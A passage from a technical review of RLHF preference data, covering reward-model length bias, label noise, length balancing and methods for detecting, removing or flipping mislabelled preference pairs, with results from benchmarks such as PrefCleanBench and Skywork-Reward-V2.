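Removing the easy pairs is a better test. The team trained new reward models on roughly the half of each dataset where the original model had been least confident. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack. Reward model accuracy on Stack dropped by more than 10 points, to 59.5%. Policies trained with the new reward models did not beat the standard ones, winning 44% of comparisons on WebGPT and Stack and 50% on RLCD.

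Easy pairs may strengthen the bias, but these results suggest they are not its main source. Removing them from RLCD also made the dataset look more like WebGPT, with margins clustered even more tightly around zero, so the model had apparently learned something besides length from the easy pairs.

### Does label noise strengthen the link with length?

Wrong labels could make a reward model rely more on length. Every pair whose responses differ in length provides some evidence about whether people prefer longer answers, while only a few pairs provide evidence about, for example, whether a proof is valid. Randomly flipped labels weaken both kinds of evidence, but the model has far more examples from which to learn a general preference for length.

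The experiment with flipped HH-RLHF labels somewhat supports this idea, but less than its headline comparison suggests. Wu compares a linear (Pearson) correlation of 0.16 for the original labels with a rank (Spearman) correlation of 0.39 at 50% flips. These are different statistics, and the table gives the Pearson correlation at every flip rate.

| Flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
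| Pearson correlation with length | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

When the same statistic is used throughout, the link between score and length strengthens up to a flip rate of 30%, then returns to its starting level at 50%. The correlation with word count rises in the same way, from 0.16 to 0.28. Wu attributes the drop at 50% to scores being compressed towards zero, but shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change a Pearson correlation. More likely, scores still rose with length but not linearly, or a few outliers lowered the Pearson correlation.

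Moderate noise therefore increased this reward model's dependence on length, or on something correlated with length. With 30% of the labels flipped, length still accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores. That figure pools responses to thousands of different prompts, so it is not comparable with the 0.55 to 0.72 from 2023.

If this result holds more widely, balancing the lengths would fix only part of the problem in a noisy dataset. Random label flips also bring the longer response's win rate closer to 50%. For example, flipping 30% of the labels lowers a 60% win rate to 54%. A noisy dataset can therefore look better balanced than a clean one while producing a reward model that relies more on length.

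### What developers do

Some developers have balanced the data for reward models used in real products. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a Chinese chatbot with 221,866 human comparisons. The developers grouped the pairs by the absolute difference in length between the two responses, then evened out how often the longer and shorter responses won within each group.

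They note that narrower groups remove more of the bias. A group covering differences from 1 to 100 tokens could hold equal numbers of longer and shorter winners and still favour length, if the longer winners are typically 90 tokens longer than the losing response and the shorter winners only 10 tokens shorter. Narrow groups prevent this but contain fewer pairs, so balancing longer and shorter winners within them may mean discarding more data. Hou and colleagues reduced bias but did not remove it entirely. Scores still varied with the task and with the style and length of responses, so they trained the policy to beat a reference answer to the same prompt instead of maximising the raw score.

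Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, balance only partially. If the longer response wins a share $f^+$ of the pairs and loses a share $f^-$, the share of longer winners in their training sample is

$$\hat f^+ = \frac{e^{f^+/\tau}}{e^{f^+/\tau} + e^{f^-/\tau}}$$

A 70% share becomes 60% when the setting $\tau$ is 1, and approaches 50% as $\tau$ increases. If $\tau$ is below about 0.47, the formula makes the imbalance worse. It also ignores the size of the length difference. The team used the resulting reward models to select data for DPO, and the selection became less effective when they removed both the balancing and a separate length penalty. Because they removed the two together, the comparison doesn't show what balancing contributed.

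Developers also currently use length thresholds. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Japanese model trained with DPO. For each prompt, the model generated four responses and an AI judge scored them. For most prompts, the team paired the best response with the worst if the best scored above 6 out of 10 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They then dropped the pair if one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This left 154,561 pairs for the smaller version of the model and 144,131 for the larger.

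The judge scored depth and specificity, among other qualities, and longer answers often have more of both. The threshold doesn't correct for a judge that regularly prefers the longer of two answers within the limit. It also applies only to the final answer, so a pair can pass even if the reasoning before one answer is several times longer than the reasoning before the other. The DPO loss covers both the reasoning and the answer. The evaluation doesn't compare models trained with and without the rule, so we don't know whether it helped.

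Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so length affects its loss directly as well as through the preference labels. A separate reward model's loss does not have this direct effect. Removing length-imbalanced pairs may change the two effects differently. In the 2023 experiments, DPO lengthened responses from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack.

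How the pairs were made matters too. Many recent datasets take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected response from a weak one. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, pairs chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters with rejected responses from one with 0.6 billion. If the stronger model usually writes more, length indicates which model wrote a response and therefore predicts the label. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) finds that length is such a shortcut in DPO data built from pairs of Qwen models and pairs of Gemma models. For everyday chat, *Olmo 3* describes trying to promote concise responses during DPO.

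Removing the difference in length may not be enough, because responses can still differ in formatting. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, one pair of Olmo 2 models produced responses of nearly the same length, but DPO on those responses still gave poor results. The responses were formatted differently, for instance in their use of bold type, and a simple classifier could tell them apart. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to rely on these formatting differences.

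Before removing length-imbalanced pairs, a developer also has to check whether the chosen or the rejected responses are longer. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports that rejected responses in the Skywork preference data average 2,337 tokens, compared with 2,057 for chosen ones. The paper selects pairs by difficulty, not length, but the tenth of the data it keeps has much longer responses than the full dataset. A filter can therefore change the response lengths a model learns from even when it was designed for another purpose.

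### When the longer answer really is better

Labels that favour longer responses are sometimes mistaken, but they are correct when the longer response is preferred for an extra step, a necessary warning or a better explanation, all of which can add length. Length filtering is based on the assumption that a preference for longer responses is a mistake, so it can remove correct labels too.

One WebGPT question is about which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before PPO, the policy gave a short, wrong answer, paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, but added a long explanation that wrongly describes a magnetic force between the two metals. The longer answer should be preferred despite this mistake because it names the right mixture. Deleting the pair would remove a correct example about magnets, but keeping it could teach the reward model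 to favour long explanations.

Balancing can't separate these two lessons. Suppose the longer response wins a share $f$ of all pairs, with $f$ above one half, and a developer randomly discards longer winners until the two sides are equal. Each longer winner survives with probability $(1-f)/f$, and every shorter winner survives. For any given comparison, the odds that the longer response wins change as follows:

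$$\text{odds after balancing} = \frac{1-f}{f} \times \text{odds before balancing}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, balancing moves every margin towards the shorter response by $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$. For RLCD, $f$ is 63.1%, so the shift is 0.54. If 60% of people sincerely prefer the detailed answer to the earlier question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, balancing lowers that answer's odds from 1.5 to 0.88. It then wins only 47% of the time, so the ideal ranking reverses.

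Balancing would restore the correct margins if annotators' bias had added exactly 0.54 to every longer response, but it adds a systematic error in the opposite direction if their preference for detail was genuine. Unless annotators had clear instructions about how much detail to prefer, a developer can't tell from the labels which of these is true.

The right length also depends on the task. Singhal and colleagues trained another reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, and its scores correlated with response length at about −0.3. Training a policy against it with PPO did not lengthen the policy's responses. The researchers point out that a short response, such as a refusal, is often harmless.

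Balancing a dataset that combines tasks like these can worsen the length imbalance in one of them. Suppose the longer response wins 45 of 50 helpfulness pairs and 15 of 50 harmlessness pairs, or 60% overall. Randomly discarding a third of the pairs that the longer response wins brings the overall rate to 50%. The longer response now wins 86% of the remaining helpfulness pairs, down from 90%, but only 22% of the harmlessness pairs, down from 30%. Correcting an imbalance that came from helpfulness has strengthened the preference for short responses on harmlessness. Balancing each task separately would bring both to 50%, but it would also erase any real difference in how much detail the two tasks need.

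*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) splits a DPO training dataset by response length into "long" and "short" subsets, and its results suggest that both are useful. Training on the full mixture gave the best average score, 52.81, and the paper credits the short subset with limiting length bias. The mixture also had the most data, which may explain part of its advantage.

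A length-ratio threshold can remove useful evidence on prompts where the right length matters most. If a user asks for a complete tutorial, one response may cover every step while the other stops after the introduction. The complete tutorial could be twice as long, so a maximum ratio of 1.5 would delete the pair. The reward model would still learn from comparisons between tutorials of similar length, but it would get less evidence that an unfinished tutorial is worse.

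A limit on the length ratio is especially strict with short answers. A limit of 1.5 removes a pair of replies of 20 and 40 tokens to a factual question, although they differ by a single sentence, but it keeps two essays of 1,000 and 1,400 tokens. The filter therefore tends to remove comparisons in which a direct answer beats one with an unnecessary extra sentence, which are some of the best examples for teaching a reward model to prefer concise answers. A limit on the absolute difference would keep these comparisons but remove more pairs of long responses.

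A length penalty, or a correction applied to the scores after training as in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), keeps length-imbalanced pairs in the training data, but it can also overcorrect. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* cautions that shorter answers aren't always better. If the reward model will score both one-line answers and full tutorials in use, its training data needs comparisons in which a much longer response rightly wins and others in which it rightly loses.

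## Which methods find and remove noisy pairs, and do they help?

A length filter discards pairs regardless of whether their labels are right. Other methods try to find the wrong labels so that a developer can remove those pairs or swap their chosen and rejected responses. Datasets don't show which labels are wrong, so these methods look for labels that conflict with a model's judgement.

A reward model's rankings also differ from some correct labels. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the labelling errors. Its rankings then differ from 80% of the wrong labels and 20% of the correct ones. Flagging every pair where the ranking and label differ would flag 26% of the dataset, but only 31% of the flagged pairs would be mislabelled.

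In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used one outside reward model to score five public DPO datasets. In four of them, the model scored the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs. A reward model with 75% accuracy would disagree with 25% of the labels even if every label were correct. Djuhera and colleagues conclude that a single signal is not enough for filtering, and they combined reward scores with ratings of prompt quality and task type.

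### Margins from models trained on the same data

One method sorts preference pairs by their average margin and treats the lowest as mislabelled. Wang and colleagues calculated these averages from ten reward models, each trained on HH-RLHF in a different random order. One pair at the high end, with an average margin of 9.16, has a chosen reply that refuses to reveal a singer's home address and a rejected reply that supplies one.

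Averaging over the ten models evens out differences from training order, but all ten learned from the same labels, so this method, like Cleanlab, can miss a bias that most annotators share. The models may also have memorised a wrong label, which gives the pair a positive margin and hides the error.

The method also treats sincere minority choices as errors. If 73% of people prefer one response, 27% of honest labels favour the other, and models that have learned the majority view give those labels a negative margin. Removing them all makes the preference look unanimous, which raises the best-fitting Bradley-Terry margin from 1 towards infinity.

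Wang and colleagues tested the effect of low-margin pairs by dividing the training data into ten equal groups by margin and training a new reward model on each group alone. Models trained on the lowest two groups did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. The other groups produced useful models, although the highest-margin group did not produce the best one. Flipping the labels in the lowest two groups and retraining produced useful models from those groups too.

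Mislabelling would produce this pattern, but so would the way the groups were selected. The lowest groups contain the labels that most strongly contradict the rest of the dataset, so a model trained on them alone learns the opposite preferences. Flipping these labels replaces each one with the ten models' prediction, which is a good training label whenever the models are accurate. GPT-4 disagreed with most of the lowest-margin validation labels, which is stronger evidence of mislabelling because GPT-4 judged the responses without using the margins.

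Wang and colleagues also corrected the labels and trained a reward model on the full dataset. They tested it and a standard reward model on the original validation labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two sets of labels agreed. The standard model did better on the original labels, so a developer who tested only on those would have rejected the correction. Its accuracy on them peaked at around 4,500 training steps and then declined, and it fluctuated on the other two sets. The model trained on corrected labels was more stable across all three sets and did better overall.

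In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the standard reward model began to drift rapidly from its starting point late in training, while the policy trained on the corrected reward model drifted steadily. In GPT-4's evaluation, using the corrected reward model clearly improved the policy's replies to harmful prompts but improved its replies to ordinary requests less.

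### A vote among outside reward models

Reward models trained on other data are less likely to have learned a dataset's particular errors, so developers can use a committee of them to check its labels. Each model scores both responses in a pair, and a higher score for the rejected response counts as a vote against the label. The developer then flags pairs where a majority of the models, or all of them, vote against the label.

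The table extends the earlier example, in which 10% of labels are wrong and each model ranks 80% of pairs correctly.

| Rule | Pairs flagged | Flagged pairs that are mislabelled | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 26% | 31% | 80% |
| At least four of six models, independent errors | 11% | 86% | 90% |
| All six models, independent errors | 3% | 99.8% | 26% |
| Six models that make identical errors | 26% | 31% | 80% |

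A committee can therefore be much better than one model, but only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Members of real committees share some mistakes but not all. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found that 16 of the top 20 models on the RewardBench leaderboard either shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, picked the six models for their committee from that leaderboard. Liu and colleagues report results for four of the six on the hardest comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse response has the more appealing style. These four were between 42.1% and 55.8% accurate, close to chance. A committee of such models may therefore flag a correct label as noisy when the annotator chose a plain, accurate answer over a polished, mistaken one.

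Votes can also flag a pair because its prompt is poor. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that a majority of the committee had voted against and 50 that the committee had kept. Many of the flagged prompts were greetings or vague questions, or asked for product descriptions without giving any information about the products. Models tend to answer such prompts with generic or invented text, so there may be no good reason to prefer either response.

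### An AI judge

A general-purpose language model can check labels without a reward model. Yeh and Li gave GPT-4o each prompt with its two responses in random order, asked it to rate both from 1 to 10, and flagged the pair if the rejected response scored higher. Checking all of HH-RLHF this way cost about $350.

GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail, so it may have treated a preference for a concise answer as an error. It also had no way to flag a pair for having two bad responses. Yeh and Li examined 100 pairs on which GPT-4o and the committee disagreed, and found that the two responses were usually similar in quality. They argue that when both responses were harmful, GPT-4o had to choose one and so kept about half of these pairs, whereas the committee's votes were mixed and the committee removed more of them.

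Mixed votes alone would make the committee remove fewer pairs than a judge that opposes half of the labels. If six models vote at random, at least four oppose the label only 34% of the time. The explanation could still be right if the committee's models tend to vote the same way, or if GPT-4o often gives tied scores, since it keeps tied pairs.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much each training pair raises or lowers the error on a separate validation set, without retraining the model for every pair. Write $L_i$ for the loss on training pair $i$, $L_j$ for the loss on validation pair $j$, and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. Increasing the weight of pair $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ moves the model's parameters by $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L_i$. The loss on validation pair $j$ then changes by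 $\varepsilon$ times

$$I(i,j) = -\nabla L_j^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L_i$$

A positive value means that training on pair $i$ makes the model worse on pair $j$. For the Bradley-Terry loss, with margins $m_i$ and $m_j$, this becomes

$$I(i,j) = -\big(1-\sigma(m_i)\big)\big(1-\sigma(m_j)\big)\, \nabla m_j^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla m_i$$

The factor $1-\sigma(m_i)$ gives more weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's predictions, as it does in ordinary training. The gradients and $H$ determine whether a pair's influence is harmful, which is the case if the parameter changes that raise the pair's margin lower the margins of validation pairs.

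Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) tested this on a separate 1-billion-parameter reward model in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from the Reddit dataset that includes the beach post. To keep the calculation manageable, they trained and analysed only a small set of added weights, about 0.12% of the model's total. They averaged each training pair's influence over 100 validation pairs, removed the most harmful training pairs and retrained the model.

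Removing 10% of the pairs raised test accuracy by 1.5% over training on all the data. This was the largest gain at any removal rate, but it was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy near 65% is about 3 points. At the same removal rate, influence functions did better than both random removal and gradient similarity, which uses the same formula without $H$. Gradient similarity was about as good as random removal at finding harmful pairs.

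The comparison with random removal makes this a better-controlled test than most, but the setting was unusual. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias deleted the Reddit posts to save computation, so the reward model saw only the summaries. In the beach example, the model could not check whether the date was the writer's first. Without the post, a label that correctly favours the more accurate summary could look arbitrary, and the method might remove it as harmful.

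Influence functions also depend on the validation labels. If those labels favour long responses, training pairs in which a short response rightly wins will look harmful. If a kind of prompt is rare, there may be no similar validation pair to show that its training pairs help. A developer could choose validation pairs from the deployment distribution, so that the method keeps training pairs that help there. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias drew theirs from the same dataset as the training pairs, so their experiment does not test this.

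### Removing a pair or flipping its label

Once a method has flagged a pair, the developer can remove it, so that it contributes nothing to training, or flip its label. If a share $c$ of the flipped labels is correct and the errors are random, then by the earlier calculation for nearly even preferences, each flipped pair is worth about $(2c-1)^2$ of a correctly labelled pair. This is 64% if 90% of the flips are right, but only 4% if 60% are right.

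On this calculation, flipping looks better whenever most of the flips are right, but a detector's mistakes follow a pattern. If a committee favours polished style, it will repeatedly flip correct labels on pairs where the plainer answer is better, and the model will learn the wrong preference for that kind of pair. In Wu's experiments, patterned flips like these did far more damage than the same number of random ones. Removing the pairs loses evidence but doesn't teach the model the wrong preference. Flipping also doesn't help when both responses are equally good or both are harmful.

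Yeh and colleagues combined flipping and removal on HH-RLHF. They flipped labels that none of their eight reward models agreed with, since many of these were mistakes. They removed harmlessness pairs when only one to three models agreed with the label, because both replies were often bad, and kept the rest. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated the resulting DPO policy at least as good as one trained on the original data.

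They also report that the policy's implicit reward model was 83% accurate on the test set, compared with 72% for a policy trained on the original data. However, they tested the first on a cleaned version of the test set and the second on the uncleaned version. Cleaning the test set removes or flips disputed labels, which can raise accuracy even if the model has learned nothing new.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

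Yeh and Li built a benchmark, PrefCleanBench, to compare 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions. For each method, they cleaned a dataset, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data's chosen responses and then trained it further with DPO. They scored the resulting policy's answers with an outside gold reward model. They did not train a separate reward model on the cleaned data, so the results show how cleaning affects policies.

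Eight of the methods removed or flipped pairs that had low average margins or were flagged by GPT-4o, by a majority of the six-model committee or by all six models. The other five used simpler measures, such as the number of topics in a prompt or how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. The table gives the average gold reward for ten of the 14 training runs on each dataset, including the run without cleaning.

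| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Average margin, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Average margin, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
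| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward of all 13 methods on each of the four datasets, and it was the only method that beat no cleaning on all of them. Cleaning raised the reward in 22 of 52 cases, so a developer who picked a method at random would have been more likely to lower the reward than raise it.

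Removing noisy pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of the benchmark's 20 comparisons. Two of the four exceptions came from the unanimous vote, whose flips are the most likely to be correct. The largest difference came from the majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removal raised the reward from 6.32 to 8.48 and flipping the same pairs lowered it to 3.18.

Majority-vote removal also raised the gold reward in 26 of 28 tests with seven other training algorithms. With one of them, CPO, the reward on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.92 to 4.31. Yet GPT-4o rated the CPO policy trained on the cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on the uncleaned data in 70.5% of comparisons, so the two measures contradict each other.

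When Yeh and Li tried four other base models, the gains depended more on the dataset. Removing pairs by majority vote improved all four models on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contain many harmful prompts. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the reward in only three of eight tests, and one of those gains was just 0.004.

### How much data to remove

A developer who filters by average margin must choose what share of pairs to remove. Yeh and Li tried four removal rates with DPO on Llama 3 8B, and the table gives the gold rewards.

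| Pairs removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

The paper concludes that removing between 20% and 30% of pairs works best, which is close to earlier estimates of the noise in HH-RLHF. Its rewards don't support a general rule, because the best removal rate varied by dataset. It was 30% on HH-RLHF, 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% on HelpSteer2, while on UltraFeedback every increase in the rate made the policy worse. The rewards also rise and fall between neighbouring rates, often by more than the 0.14 points that majority-vote removal gained on UltraFeedback.

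In the main comparison, Yeh and Li report results for the removal rate that performed best on each dataset. This gives filtering by average margin an advantage, because its result is the best of four attempts and may partly reflect luck. Majority voting had no removal rate to tune, so it won without this advantage.

### Could something other than cleaner labels explain the gains?

PrefCleanBench also reports a win-tie rate, which is how often GPT-4o rates the answer from the policy trained on cleaned data at least as good as the original policy's. If the two policies are equally good and a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, this rate is $(1+t)/2$, so a rate above 50% doesn't prove that cleaning helped. With 30% ties, two equally good policies would give a rate of 65%, the same as majority-vote removal had on UltraFeedback. All 13 methods had a win-tie rate of at least 58% on that dataset,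 although ten of them lowered the gold reward.

Yeh and Li also did not remove the same number of pairs at random for comparison. Training made one pass over the data, so removing pairs also meant fewer updates to the policy. The filter that kept the 6,000 most complex prompts discarded most of HH-RLHF's training pairs without checking any labels, yet the reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72. Removing pairs by average margin or by GPT-4o's verdict raised it less. The prompts the filter kept may have been better, but training on less data could also have helped.

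Before DPO, each policy was fine-tuned to imitate the chosen responses in its own version of the dataset. Removing a pair of bad responses therefore also removes a bad example to imitate, while flipping a label makes the policy imitate the other response. This might improve the policy even if its preferences don't become more accurate. A separate reward model might not benefit in the same way, because it doesn't learn to write responses.

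On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs selected by the unanimous rule almost halved the reward, to 3.27. The majority rule removes all of those pairs and others, yet using it raised the reward to 8.48. Two other gold models ranked the policies in the same order, so the difference does not come from one model's scoring. The extra pairs may have been especially harmful, or results may vary widely between training runs. Yeh and Li report no repeated runs or error bars that would help to decide between these explanations.

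The method came first on all four datasets, which is unlikely to be luck but could plausibly result from biases that the committee shares with the gold models. The gold model was not on the committee, but many leading reward models have similar training data, and one of the two other gold models came from the same series as a committee member. If the committee and the gold models score the same style highly, filtering would push the policy towards that style and so raise its gold scores. A new human comparison of the policies would be a stronger test.

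### Evidence from reward models

The Skywork-Reward-V2 project tested filtering on separate reward models. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Human annotators followed detailed instructions to check some of the pairs, using search engines to verify facts and AI assistants to run code. AI judges then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

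The team trained a gold reward model on the human labels and used it as a filter. At the largest scale, they kept a pair if its label agreed with this model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model they had trained so far. If a pair failed, they could flip its label instead of discarding it. To test these decisions, they asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped pairs. The table shows how often people agreed with the original label on kept pairs and with the new label on flipped ones.

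| Models used as the filter | Agreement on kept pairs | Agreement on flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One older 8-billion-parameter reward model | 69% | 57% |
| That model and an older 27-billion-parameter one | 71% | 60% |
| Gold reward model trained on human labels | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and the best current reward model | 86% | 92% |

Adding the second older model barely helped, possibly because both older models came from the same project and made many of the same mistakes. The gold model may have done better partly because it learned from the team's own annotation rules, which the people checking the samples may also have followed.

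If we count a label as correct when humans agree with it, a label flipped by the single older model is worth about 2% of a correct one, compared with 71% for a label flipped by the final filter. This may help explain why flipping did so badly in PrefCleanBench, whose committee included a version of the older 27-billion-parameter model. Humans agreed with 61% of that model's flips when it was used alone.

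Liu and colleagues then trained reward models on data from successive rounds of curation. These are their average benchmark scores after eight rounds.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| All pairs with their original labels | 72.2 |
| Automatic filtering, rejected pairs removed | 74.2 |
| Automatic filtering, rejected pairs flipped | 74.5 |
| Human-guided filtering, rejected pairs removed | 79.0 |
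| Human-guided filtering, rejected pairs flipped | 83.0 |

Flipping the rejected pairs added 4 points compared with removing them when there was human guidance, but flipping lowered the score in six of the eight rounds with automatic filtering alone. Whether to remove or flip pairs therefore seems to depend mainly on how reliably the filter identifies wrong labels.

Random removal is unlikely to explain the gain from human-guided filtering. The score for unfiltered data rose only from 70.0 to 72.2 as the dataset grew over the eight rounds, so dataset size made little difference. Later, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not produce a better model than the small starting dataset.

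The quality of the human checking also mattered. In a separate test, a reward model trained on the starting data scored 71.0. Adding pairs checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4, but the team's samples had differed by as much before any checking. The score rose to 72.1 when annotators had guidance written for each pair, and to 74.2 with the full procedure, which included search and other tools. Filtering with AI judges alone added only 0.1 points in a similar test.

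The finished 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. On RM-Bench's hardest comparisons, it scored 86.5% and the earlier model scored 54.0%. An experimental version that also used flipped pairs averaged 88.6. Filtering was only one cause of these gains. The finished model also trained on 26 million pairs, and the choice of base model made a large difference, since a Qwen model of the same size trained on the same data averaged 79.3.

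The new reward model was also better for training a policy. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B, which started with an average score of 33.2 on four benchmarks of open-ended requests and conversation. Training against an older Skywork reward model lowered the score to 31.6, while training against the new one raised it to 40.9. Both reward models had 8 billion parameters, but their training data differed in amount as well as quality, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

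The improvement took about nine months of human work, in which fewer than 20 annotators labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair.

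## What does a reward model lose when difficult or contested pairs are filtered out?

Filters meant to remove wrong labels can also remove correct ones, because they select pairs by disagreement, either among annotators or between a label and a model. People disagree most about pairs that are hard to judge or come down to taste, and Pan and colleagues note that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. Filtering therefore removes these kinds of comparison far more often than others, but the reward model still has to score responses of those kinds in deployment.

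### Filtering as a change of distribution

Let $k$ be the probability that a filter keeps a given labelled pair. If the original pairs follow the distribution $P$, the remaining pairs follow

$$P_{\text{filtered}}(\text{pair}) = \frac{k(\text{pair})\,P(\text{pair})}{\mathbb{E}_P[k]}$$

A filter that uses only the prompt and the responses changes the mix of pairs but not the share of labels that favour each response in a pair. If a filter also uses the label, keeping those that favour response A with probability $k_A$ and those that favour B with probability $k_B$, it multiplies the odds that A wins by $k_A/k_B$, as length balancing does.

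Filtering changes the mix of pairs, which can move the training data away from the deployment distribution. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs on which two annotators agree. At the agreement rates in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, this rule would remove about 35% of pairs from the optimised policy but only 20% of the easiest pairs, even though the reward model has to score the optimised policy's summaries.

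### Sixty annotators against forty

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two answers about gold and silver necklaces, and 60 prefer the detailed one. The ideal Bradley-Terry margin is $\ln(60/40)$, or 0.41. If a filter removes the 40 dissenting labels as errors, the remaining 60 all favour the detailed answer. The loss on each is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, so no finite margin minimises it. The margin the model learns then depends on settings such as the number of training steps, and no longer on how many annotators agreed.

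Agreement rules have a milder effect. If $n$ annotators choose independently, they all pick the detailed answer with probability $0.6^n$ and the short one with probability $0.4^n$. Among the pairs that survive, the odds in favour of the detailed answer are therefore $1.5^n$, so the ideal margin is $n$ times 0.41. The table shows what the filtered data implies and that margin's average loss on all 100 original labels.

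| Labels kept | Ideal margin | Implied support for the detailed answer | Loss on all 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.41 | 60% | 0.673 |
| Only where two annotators agree | 0.81 | 69% | 0.692 |
| All but half of the dissenting labels | 1.10 | 75% | 0.727 |
| Only where five annotators agree | 2.03 | 88% | 0.935 |
| All but the dissenting labels | Unlimited | 100% | Unlimited |

A margin of zero, which amounts to guessing, has a loss of 0.693. The last three filters therefore give worse probabilities than guessing. The ranking never changes, so accuracy on the original labels stays at 60%. If the developer filters the test set in the same way, accuracy appears to rise to 88% under the five-annotator rule and to 100% when no dissent remains.

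A developer can correct the five-annotator margins by dividing every score by five, because the rule multiplies every ideal margin by five. Rescaling can't recover the margins if all dissenting labels are removed. For example, suppose 88% of people prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one, a margin of 2, and 60% prefer a detailed answer to a short one, a margin of about 0.4. If the margins add, a short accurate answer should beat a detailed inaccurate one by about 1.6. Without the dissenting labels, both preferences look unanimous, and the data no longer shows that accuracy matters more.

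The filter's effect on the 40 people who prefer the short answer depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N picks the detailed answer at either margin, so those users lose out with or without the filter. A policy trained with a KL penalty can still give both answers. If it starts out equally likely to give either and $\beta$ is 0.5, it should write the detailed answer 69% of the time at the ideal margin, but 98% at the five-annotator margin. The dissenting labels may also follow a pattern the reward model could have learned, such as experts wanting shorter answers than beginners.

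### The case for dropping close pairs

The best-controlled evidence for filtering comes from Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained an initial reward model on about 120,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and measured the absolute difference between the scores it gave the two responses in each pair. They then trained a new reward model on only the pairs with the largest differences. This filter mainly removes pairs with nearly equal scores. Because it ignores which response the label favours, it can keep pairs in which the initial model scored the rejected response much higher.

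As a check, GPT-4 judged 512 training pairs 12 times each. In the fifth of pairs with the smallest score differences, it gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs and matched the original labels less than half the time. In the fifth with the largest differences, it gave the same answer all 12 times on over half of the pairs and matched 83% of the labels.

Lin, Lu and colleagues then optimised policies with PPO and used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. The table gives the best win rate for each approach. The last row shows a policy trained by DPO, with differences taken from its implicit reward model.

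| Model | Before preference training | All pairs | Random subset | Largest differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% (40% of pairs kept) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% (60% kept) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% (50% kept) |
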